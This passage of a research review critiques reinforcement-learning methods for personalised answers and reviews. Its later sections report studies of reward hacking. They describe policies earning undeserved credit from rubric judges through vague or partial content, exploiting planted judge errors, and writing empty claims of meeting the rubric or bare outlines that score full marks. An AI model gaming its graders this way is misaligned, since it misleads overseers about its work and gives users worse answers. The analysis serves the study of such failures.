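*Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) describes PR², in which the policy searches the asker's earlier questions while it reasons. When one user asked how many papers a postdoc should expect to publish, the policy searched for the user's field and institution, found earlier posts about mathematics PhDs, and answered that one or two papers a year is common in mathematics.

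The policy's input never includes the criteria. The policy makes five attempts at each training question, and Qwen2.5-32B gives each final answer a LaMP-QA score, which GRPO uses as the reward. Training ran for 200 steps on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

PR² also changes the advantage. The original model answers the same question without any user information, and that generic answer's score, $r_0$, enters the formula:

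$$A_i = \frac{r_i - r_0 - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The formula is meant to reward the policy for using the history only when the resulting answer beats a generic one, but as printed it doesn't do this. Suppose five answers score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the generic answer scores $r_0 = 0.4$. The best answer beats the generic one by 0.3, yet its advantage is −1.41, and the other four advantages are lower. An answer gets a positive advantage only if its score exceeds the group's average by more than $r_0$. Because $r_0$ is the same for the whole group, it doesn't change how the answers compare, and in theory it should mostly add noise. Yet removing it lowered the final scores by 0.04 to 0.05, perhaps because the code differs from the formula.

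### IAP: guessing why the user asked

*Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces IAP (Intent-Aware Personalization), which trains a model to list possible reasons for a user's question before planning and writing an answer. Someone who asks "Should I quit my job?", for example, might be comparing options or wondering whether they are burnt out. IAP trains the model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that sets separate upper and lower clipping limits and skips groups in which every answer scores the same.

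Let $S(y)$ be the rubric score of an answer $y$, again from Qwen2.5-32B, and $\bar y$ a generic answer from the original model. The reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 S(y) - \lambda_2\big[\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,\bar y) + \max(0,\,S(\bar y)-S(y))\big] - \lambda_3 L$$

The similarity term lowers the reward for answers close in meaning to the generic answer. The next term penalises answers that score below the generic answer, and $L$ penalises long lists of reasons. The $\lambda$ constants set the weights of these terms.

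IAP personalises the reward but gives the policy no user history. Two people who ask the same question therefore give the policy identical input, so it can't tailor its answer to each of them and can learn only what people who ask such questions usually want.

The paper is inconsistent about this input. Its abstract and prompt mention only the question, but its method section also includes the asker's explanation, the text the criteria came from. The scores suggest that the policy didn't see the explanation. In the self-distillation study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that read both the explanation and the criteria got full marks on 62% of training questions, though these have fewer criteria than test questions, while IAP's version of that model averaged only 0.450 on the test.

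### Where the gains come from

The table gives average scores on LaMP-QA's test questions. The first three rows are for PR² and the rest for IAP. "Rubric reward alone" means the same training without the comparison with a generic answer.

| Method and model | No training, no user data | Strongest alternative | Rubric reward alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR², Qwen2.5-3B | 0.336 | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.481 |
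| PR², Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.469 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| PR², Gemma 3 4B | 0.375 | 0.451 | 0.446 | 0.495 |
| IAP, Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.383 | 0.409 | 0.418 | 0.450 |
| IAP, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.412 | 0.457 |
| IAP, Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.542 | 0.579 |
| IAP, Gemma 3 12B | 0.536 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.575 |
| IAP, Mistral Small 24B, instruction-tuned | 0.519 | 0.540 | 0.532 | 0.595 |
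| IAP, Mistral Small 24B | 0.526 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.607 |

Both full methods beat every alternative on average, PR² by 9–12% and IAP by about 7.5%. But reinforcement learning on the rubric score was no better than simpler methods until the comparison with a generic answer was added. With the rubric reward alone, scores were within 0.01 of the strongest alternative in all nine rows. For IAP, that alternative was usually supervised fine-tuning on the best of five answers, chosen by the same judge.

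It isn't clear why comparing an answer with a generic one helps, since this adds no information about the user. In IAP, the comparison gives rubric points more weight when an answer scores below the generic one, and rewards answers that differ from it. Amirizaniani and colleagues removed both parts together, so their results don't show which one matters.

The gains also depend on settings. PR² retrieves three earlier questions per search. When it retrieved one or five instead, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.459 and 0.467 respectively, just below the strongest alternative's 0.469. IAP did best with groups of five answers. With groups of seven, its average lead over the strongest alternative fell from 0.038 to 0.016. The IAP paper cites this comparison as a reason for choosing five, but the comparison used the test questions, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too large.

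IAP's figures also have smaller problems. Its scores for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B before training are the same as those *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* gives for the instruction-tuned version, to four decimal places in all three subject areas. One of the two papers may have attached them to the wrong model. Another of IAP's tables lists the score for the base version of Gemma 3 12B as 0.585 instead of 0.575.

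IAP tested the reasons its trained policy inferred by replacing or removing them. On arts questions, the trained version of the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 0.410 with its own list of reasons, 0.203 with a reason from another arts question and 0.065 with none. IAP concludes that the inferred reasons capture what the user wants. But a reason from a different question would be wrong for anyone asking this one. The untrained model had scored 0.293 on arts questions without any list, so the fall to 0.065 may only mean that the trained model can't work without the list it learned to write. A better control would use the reasons of another person who had asked the same question.

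### One judge for training and testing

Qwen2.5-32B gave both the rewards and the test scores for PR² and IAP. Neither paper reports a human evaluation or a second judge, so the size of the real improvement is unknown.

A judge's score can be written as $J = T + B$, where $T$ is how well the answer actually covers the criteria and $B$ is the judge's error. Training can raise either. Testing on new questions rules out memorised answers but not gains in $B$, because the judge makes the same kinds of error on new questions. If it gives full marks whenever an answer mentions a criterion in a heading, a policy that learns to add such headings will also score higher on the test.

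The judge could make errors of this kind, since it agreed with people only 73% of the time in Salemi and Zamani's tests. A small change in scores would also be enough to produce the reported gains. With five criteria, raising the score on one from 1 to 2 adds 0.1 to the total. PR²'s lead of 0.056 on the 7-billion-parameter model therefore equals one such increase in just over half of the answers. IAP's average lead of 0.038 equals one such increase in about four out of ten answers.

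Both papers report statistically significant gains, but a significance test can't detect bias in the judge. They also report that rewards rose during training without collapsing, which is weak reassurance because in Gao and colleagues' experiments the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. The KL penalty did little to restrain either policy, since its coefficient was 0.001, compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath.

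Using the same judge for training and evaluation distorts some comparisons more than others. It gives a policy trained on the judge's scores an unfair advantage over an untrained model, which was never optimised for those scores. Comparing the policy with a model fine-tuned on the best of five answers is fairer because the same judge picked those answers, but choosing among five answers exploits the judge's errors less than 200 steps of reinforcement learning does.

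The benchmark also measures only coverage. An answer loses nothing for including material the asker didn't want, so a policy can gain points by including more material for everyone. PR²'s answers became shorter during the first 100 steps and longer afterwards, while the reward rose throughout, so length alone can't explain the gains. However, the paper reports no comparison between answers of equal length.

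PR² and IAP show that a policy can learn to score higher on user-specific rubrics it has never seen, but not that the people who asked would prefer the new answers.

### Learning from the rubric word by word

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, even if only one sentence met a criterion. GRASP, the method in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, uses the same criteria to give feedback on each word.

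It starts with two copies of one model. The student sees the question and ten of the user's earlier questions. The teacher, which doesn't change, also sees the criteria and the asker's explanation. The student writes an answer, and at each token both copies predict what should come next. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

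where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part the student has already written. In one example, the answer had reached the words "Given your". Before training, the student gave "cat" a probability of about 0.00004 as the next word, and the teacher gave it 0.99. After training, the student gave it 0.87. At test time the student works alone, without the criteria.

The teacher sometimes writes poor answers even when given the criteria, so GRASP trains only on questions for which the teacher's answer gets full marks. This filter kept between 37% and 81% of the questions, depending on the model.

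The study also trained its own version of IAP, with the user's history added to the prompt. The planner in the table is the one Salemi and Zamani introduced.

| Model | Past questions in the prompt | Fine-tuning on best of five | Planner | IAP | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.405 | 0.420 | 0.461 | 0.398 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.428 | 0.444 | 0.464 | 0.484 | 0.536 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.450 | 0.459 | 0.526 | 0.499 | 0.566 |
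| Qwen3-4B | 0.518 | 0.523 | 0.614 | 0.500 | 0.618 |

GRASP beat IAP on all four models. On two of them, IAP did worse than putting the user's past questions in the prompt. IAP may have been tuned less carefully than GRASP in this comparison, but on Qwen2.5-7B it scored higher than in the original IAP paper. With Qwen3-4B, GRASP was barely ahead of the planner, which doesn't train the answering model.

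The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, again gave the test scores and also chose the training questions and the best checkpoint. GRASP never trains the student to maximise those scores, so the student has fewer opportunities to learn the judge's errors. However, the teacher reads the same criteria that the judge later checks, and the paper reports no human evaluation.

In a further experiment, the teacher received criteria belonging to other questions, and the scores fell to between 0.405 and 0.516, no better than with past questions in the prompt. The gain therefore depends on having the right criteria. But like IAP's random reasons, these criteria were wrong for the question as well as the user, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from matching the user's taste.

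When the teacher received only one of the correct criteria, GRASP kept between 64% and 75% of its gain over putting past questions in the prompt. This may not mean that an incomplete rubric is still useful, because the teacher may have worked out the missing criteria from the asker's full explanation. The teacher's standard prompt contains that explanation, and the paper doesn't report removing it for this variant.

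### Written critiques in place of scores

In VAC, the method from *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, a second model reads the answer, the user's history and their explanation of the question, then writes a critique. Unlike a score of 0.6, a critique can specify what the policy should change. For example, one user asked how to tell when simmering turkey stock was done, and the critique of the first answer called for specific signs of doneness and cooking times by type of bone.

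The policy revises its answer in response to a critique, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to write the revised version straight away. The critic is also trained, by writing 16 critiques of each answer and being reinforced on the one whose revision scores highest on the rubric. This cycle ran three times, and most of the improvement came in the first two.

VAC's policy, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.469, compared with 0.453 for the planner and 0.442 for a form of reinforcement learning with rubric scores. In each of three rounds, the reinforcement learning method generated 16 answers to each question and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. VAC did worse than both on arts questions, so its lead came from the other two fields.

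VAC is the only one of these LaMP-QA methods with a human evaluation. Two annotators compared its answers with the planner's on 100 questions. They preferred VAC's in 44% of comparisons and the planner's in 23%, and called the rest ties. They judged the answers by the asker's explanation and the criteria. The result is therefore evidence that VAC covers the criteria better, but it doesn't show which answers the askers would have chosen. The annotators did not compare VAC with reinforcement learning.

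Based on these results, reinforcement learning with a single score is not the best-supported way to use a correct rubric. GRASP beat one version of it and VAC beat another, but neither study tested GRPO with the rubric score as its only reward, or PR². Comparing scores across papers can't show which method is better. Without training or user data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.378 in the PR² experiments and 0.422 in GRASP's, which used the instruction-tuned version. That difference is much larger than the gap between PR²'s final score of 0.526 and GRASP's 0.536.

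Both alternatives also need the asker's explanation of the current request, which a collection of reviews doesn't provide. For the kitchen reviewer, VAC's critic and GRASP's teacher would have only an inferred rubric, and nobody knows how well either method would work with one.

### Revising drafts with an inferred style profile

In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) infer criteria from a user's past texts, but they use these only to revise drafts, as PREFINE does, not to train a policy.

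The SP-Refine method gives a language model four of the user's texts and asks it to fill in a style profile covering 28 aspects, such as sentence length, hedging and closing moves. For most aspects, the model records a pattern, quotes evidence for it and notes what to avoid. It then drafts a new text from the user's four texts and revises the draft twice to fit the profile, scoring itself after each revision.

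Patel and colleagues tested SP-Refine with three commercial models on LongLaMP's abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts. Compared with putting the same four samples in the prompt with a brief instruction, SP-Refine raised word-overlap scores by 10.2% on average. A judge model rated its style higher in eight of nine settings, by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, was also one of the three models that wrote the texts, and no people rated them.

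The profile accounts for only part of this. The full method did only slightly better than a single call that told the model to study the author's style silently, write a draft and check the draft. Writing from the profile without the samples was worse than the full method on all 27 measures of overlap. This supports giving a policy both the criteria and the user's reviews, because a list of habits omits much of the wording that makes a text sound like its author.

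The profiles predicted some habits in texts the model hadn't seen. One reviewer's profile included the exact sign-off that ended their next review. But the same review left out the fractional star rating that the profile had listed as a trademark. Another author wrote "we propose" although their profile had an instruction to avoid personal pronouns. The authors' own texts would lose points under rubrics based on these profiles.

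With one of the three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, revision improved the judge's rating of reviews, mainly for formatting, but slightly reduced overlap with what the reviewers had written. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model replaced some of the right words with phrases from the user's other texts. Their experiments include no policy trained with reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether revision can match one. Revision requires no training, but the user has to wait for extra model calls with every new text.

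### A learned style score for classic authors

Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) rewarded style without a list of criteria. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, they trained a small model to score how similar two passages are in style, and used that score as the main reward for GRPO.

Their training data came from 978 novels by 489 authors. Two passages from different books by the same author got a target of 1, and passages by different authors got 0. To teach the scorer about partial imitation, they had a language model rewrite between 10% and 90% of the sentences in a passage. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewritten shares in two passages, the target is

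$$s = \big((1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)\big)^2$$

rounded to the nearest tenth. Two passages by one author, each with 30% of its sentences rewritten, get a target of 0.7. All pairs came from the same genre, so that the scorer couldn't rely on subject matter alone. Before this training, the model they chose gave pairs by the same author an average similarity only 0.057 higher than pairs by different authors. Afterwards, the difference was 0.406.

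They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories in the style of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy, with smaller rewards for content and for finishing the story. Its average style score was 0.893 out of 1, higher than those of the untrained open models they compared it with. This score came from the same scorer that supplied the reward, so it has the same weakness as the LaMP-QA results. That scorer had also filtered the stories used for fine-tuning before GRPO.

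A learned score can pick up rhythms and habits that nobody would think to list as criteria. It also gives small amounts of credit for partial imitation, which a short yes/no rubric can't do. But it gives the kitchen reviewer no criteria to check or delete, and it needs longer texts. Liu and colleagues trained on whole novels and worked with passages of 500 to 3,000 words, and their scorer distinguished authors best in passages of at least 2,000 tokens. Forty short reviews of kettles and toasters provide much less evidence of style.

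## How the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors

PR² and IAP each used the same judge for training rewards and test scores, so we can't tell how much of their improvement was real and how much came from exploiting the judge's errors. Measuring this requires a second judge that the policy has never trained against. Several studies from 2026 added a second judge or planted known errors in the first, but they covered medicine, science, mathematics and general instructions rather than personalised writing.

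Suppose the kitchen reviewer has confirmed all five criteria, so the rubric is right. The policy can still raise its score without writing better reviews if it finds sentences that the judge credits by mistake.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train four copies of the same 7-billion-parameter policy, one for each combination of field (medicine or science) and judge (the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B). The labels "weak" and "strong" reflect how often each judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models before training. Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the panel graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test questions in each field. The judge and the panel used the same rubrics and scoring formula, so any gap between their scores came from their verdicts.

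A rising score can mix real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before. Let $\mathcal{C}_t$ be the set of criteria newly credited at checkpoint $t$, across all the test questions, and $\mathcal{F}_t$ the part of that set that all three panel members find unmet. If $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, the exploitation rate is

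$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{F}_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_t} w_c}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria across the kitchen reviewer's test drafts. The panel accepts five, unanimously rejects four and splits on one, so the rate is 0.4. The split verdict doesn't count as exploitation, so the measure is conservative.

Under the weak judge, the share of new credit given for criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In science, then, most of the weak judge's new credit was undeserved from the first 25 steps onwards. Under the strong judge, the share was still substantial but showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

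The rate is a share of new credit, so it rises when real improvements run out and the judge keeps making its usual mistakes, even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. A criterion whose verdict flips back and forth counts as new each time the credit returns. Real improvement did run out in the medical run with the weak judge. The panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 in the first 250 steps and had slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score was at or near its highest at the end. Whether or not the policy got better at fooling the judge, the later updates mostly rewarded it for undeserved credit.

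More capable policies had the same problem. The medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

These results depend on the panel being right. Its unanimous rejections matched the "fail" verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as its individual members' verdicts did. But the experts had graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against these judges. The panel may be less accurate on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge. The results also come from only one training run per setting.

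### A peak and then a decline

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. This test used neither the training judge nor the panel.

| Training step | Policy trained with the weak judge | Policy trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

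With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell. Mahmoud and colleagues report that this drop erased 25% of the gain, though their figures imply about 19%. The policy still ended well above the untrained model, so training with the weak judge helped overall.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline in one of their two fields. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's answers to questions from a different source than the training data. On a hard subset of HealthBench, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400–600, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, Sonnet's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where Sonnet did not on about 40%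 of the medical criteria and 37% of the science criteria.

Yang and colleagues attribute the divergence to reward hacking. They argue that if Sonnet were only stricter than GPT-4o-mini, its scores would be lower throughout, but they would not fall while GPT-4o-mini's scores rose. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the possibility that a judge's errors change as the policy's style changes. The two studies are less independent than they look, because both come from Scale AI, which supplies training data, and both use GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge.

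### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases where the training judge gave new credit and the panel unanimously refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining the judge's error, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of error | Share of cases | Criterion in the kitchen rubric | Draft that wrongly gets credit |
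|---|---|---|---|
| The text meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Compares with a product owned before | "I've owned three toasters over the years", with no comparison |
| The judge counts implied content as stated | 34.6% | Ends with who should not buy it | "It only has two slots", from which the judge infers that large families should look elsewhere |
| The text is on the right topic but lacks the specific point | 29.4% | Names one concrete flaw | "No toaster is perfect, and this one has its quirks" |

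In nearly all the cases in the first category, the judge passed a criterion with two conditions when the text met only one. These cases made up 32.9% of the total. They occurred even though the grading instructions told the judge to answer no if any part of a criterion was unmet.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect limits of rubric checking in general, not weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but both judges come from OpenAI, as do the models that described and sorted the errors. Judges from other companies might make a different mix of errors.

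In all three invented drafts, the policy is vague where the reviewer would have been specific. This is probably easy for a policy to learn. It can't use the toaster, so unless the prompt mentions a flaw, it has to invent one or stay vague. "Has its quirks" is unlikely to be wrong about any toaster, and if the judge accepts it, the policy can reuse it in reviews of other products, such as kettles.

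### Which errors the policy finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known errors in a judge to see when a policy would find them. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$r(x,y) = J(x,y) + \alpha\, b(y)$$

where $J$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the response has a planted feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5. The ordinary score stands in for real quality. When two of the researchers graded a sample themselves, their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

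The planted features were particular words or phrases, a warm closing, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus had pushed the two scores apart and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses. Because this date depends on the thresholds for the two conditions, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent starting step.

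| Planted feature | Dataset | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Warm closing | VerInstruct | | none seen |
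| Fixed format | HealthBench | | none seen |

The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a good response, meaning one with an ordinary score above 0.5, divided by the odds of finding it in any other response. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both groups. At 0.53, the odds were about half as high for good responses as for the others.

On each dataset, the policy exploited features with a higher odds ratio sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good work, training reinforces both. Self-praise mostly accompanied poor responses, so the ordinary score discouraged it. If the kitchen reviewer's better drafts tend to open with a friendly aside, and the judge overrates friendly asides, the policy should start exploiting that error early.

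The odds ratio can't be the whole explanation, however. Wang and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 in two of the settings. With a bonus of 0.3, the fixed format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the particular words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), yet exploitation of the format began much later (step 316 against 133). The same was true with a bonus of 1.0, where the odds ratios were 0.95 and 0.87 and exploitation began at steps 262 and 70. Wang and colleagues say the relationship holds at every bonus size. That may be true of features within one dataset, but these figures don't support it across datasets.

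Once exploitation had begun, most features spread quickly. The particular words on HealthBench went from 20% of responses to 60% in 18 to 29 steps, depending on the bonus. The fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each feature is to produce. When prompted directly for each feature, the untrained policy produced the fixed format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only one difficult feature.

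They think that in the two settings without exploitation, the features were too rare for the policy to discover in the available time, and that longer training might have changed the result. They didn't test this, but another study examined how rare a behaviour can be before a policy fails to find it.

#### How often the policy makes the mistake

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that GRPO can reinforce a trick only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

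$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy writes it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in each training step. Suppose a step has 256 toaster drafts, 5% of them name "takes some getting used to" as the flaw, and the judge accepts this 60% of the time. The policy then gets about eight undeserved credits per step. If the judge always accepted a string of gibberish but the policy wrote it only once in 100,000 drafts, the gibberish would get one credit about every 400 steps. The vague sentence is therefore the greater danger, even though the judge is less likely to accept it.

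Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems with 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". On its own, the policy almost never wrote these answers and didn't exploit any of them in 300 steps. So they planted the empty answers in the fine-tuning data, each in 0.3–4% of the examples, and ran GRPO with seven different judges. The policy exploited at least one empty answer in 12 runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs did it first exploit the answer that the judge accepted most often.

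Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, a fake answer that the judge accepts is often the only response in its group to earn a reward, which gives it a large advantage. On easy problems, correct answers also earn rewards, so the fake's advantage is smaller. By the same logic, the personal criteria that the policy rarely meets genuinely should be the easiest to exploit.

A judge's average accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the particular fakes the policy was writing.

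These judges compared an answer with a known solution instead of checking criteria, so applying the result to rubrics is an inference. The result is consistent with the two CHERRL settings where no exploitation occurred, and it suggests that a policy's fine-tuning data may determine which of the judge's errors it finds.

### Drafts that claim to meet the rubric

Self-praise, the feature that CHERRL's policies found last, did the most damage. The untrained policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted error raised this to 47.4. When the planted error was a bonus for particular words, the policy ended at 44.4. It ended at 43.2 with a bonus for a warm closing and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

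In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour without planting any error. They compared two ways of preparing a policy for GRPO on science rubrics. The first was fine-tuning on texts written by a larger model that had been given the rubric. The second was on-policy distillation, which works like GRASP but with the larger model as the teacher. The policy was not given the rubric in either case. Qwen3-32B then supplied the rewards for GRPO.

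After 600 steps of GRPO, a search for telltale phrases flagged claims of being correct or satisfying the rubric in 75.2% of the fine-tuned policy's responses, compared with 1.7% of the distilled policy's. For a question that required a physics derivation, the fine-tuned policy's response described a derivation and included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. The distilled policy's response contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

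Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The fine-tuned policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the judge could recognise most of the empty claims but hadn't done so under its usual instructions. Stricter grading may account for some of the fall. The distilled policy's average went from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weak evidence that its responses were honest, because the judge regraded only 1.7% of them, too few to change the average much.

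Empty claims also weakened the training signal. In 41.2% of the fine-tuned policy's groups, all eight responses received full rubric credit. If one of those eight contained a real derivation, the rubric gave GRPO no signal to favour it over responses that only claimed one.

In a second run, the responses lacked content in a different way. The larger model again had the rubric but was not instructed to maximise its score. Under GRPO, the fine-tuned policy increasingly wrote outlines of answers instead of answers. One response about solid-state drives told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, did neither, and scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of responses as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

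Wang and colleagues think the habit may have come from the larger model's texts, which could have contained such claims alongside real answers. In the first run, the larger model had instructions not to mention the rubric, but a sentence like "this derivation is complete" doesn't break that rule. The explanation is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding that a small share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data can be enough. It may also explain why a policy would adopt self-praise, which CHERRL's policies were slow to discover.

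In the kitchen reviewer's case, the policy might claim success by writing "As always, I'll be honest about the one thing that bothered me" and then not mentioning any complaint. This invented sentence would be harder to catch than a reference to "rubric criteria", because real reviewers write sentences like it. Fine-tuning on users' own texts should be safer than fine-tuning on texts written to satisfy a rubric, since people rarely write reviews to please a judge model. If the policy's prompt contains the rubric, though, the policy can repeat the exact wording of a criterion without meeting it.

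### Whether personal rubrics make exploitation easier

None of these studies used one person's rubric, so we can only infer their relevance to personalised writing. Personal rubrics probably make some kinds of exploitation easier and others harder.

A judge can more easily give undeserved credit for a vague criterion, such as "judges products by experience", than for a specific one, such as "States that water's pH changes with temperature". The way a system selects criteria could make this worse. PARL keeps a criterion only if a judge finds it in enough of the user's texts, so criteria that the judge credits too readily are more likely to be kept. Comparing real texts with imitations should remove some of these criteria, because the judge would credit them in the imitations too.

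PARL requires each criterion to describe a single feature. This should help, since the largest group of errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' study came from criteria with several parts. But even a short criterion can contain hidden parts. For example, "Compares with a product owned before" requires a comparison, an older product and a reviewer who really owned it.

Personal rubrics are also short, because they come from few texts. A short rubric gives the policy fewer errors to exploit, but each one raises the score more. The 500 medical questions sampled in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had about 26 criteria each, while PARL-A's rubrics for Amazon reviewers had four. With equal weights, one wrongly credited criterion adds about 0.04 to the score on a 26-criterion rubric and 0.25 on a four-criterion one. If the judge's errors are independent and equally frequent, the random error in the total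 is about two and a half times as large with four criteria as with 26.

Differences between users' rubrics may offer some protection, because a shared policy gains little from a trick that works on only one rubric. This protection disappears if the rubric generator gives most users the same few criteria, such as "uses a casual tone". Yang and colleagues point out that many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". A policy can meet that criterion by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

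The lack of an outside check is the hardest problem to fix. Doctors can grade a sample of a judge's medical verdicts, and their grades apply to every patient who asks the same question, but only the kitchen reviewer can say whether "the lever feels cheap" is the kind of concrete flaw they had in mind. Cai and colleagues, writing about reward models trained on preference pairs, note that a system can't expect every user to keep giving feedback, and that adding other users' data brings in conflicting preferences. The same limits would apply to correcting a judge for each user.

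A panel of stronger models could still catch a missing comparison or an unnamed flaw. Its members would probably disagree more often about taste than about medicine. The exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so more disagreement would lower it even if the policy were exploiting the judge just as much.

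## When the rubric rewards surface features instead of the preference

The policy can get worse at writing for the kitchen reviewer even if the judge makes no mistakes. The judge only checks whether a draft has a feature, such as whether a toaster review names a concrete flaw or makes a real comparison. The reviewer may not want that feature in every review, or may care about something else that usually appears with it.

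### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy they had trained with their strong judge. Their panel of three frontier models compared the policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it wasn't. The training judge's errors can hardly explain this reversal, because the same three models gave both sets of preferences.

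In the comparisons without a rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table also shows ratings for the same two models on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical prompts: untrained | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
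| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, only completeness improved. All three panel members lowered their overall rating, by between 0.74 and 1.39 points.

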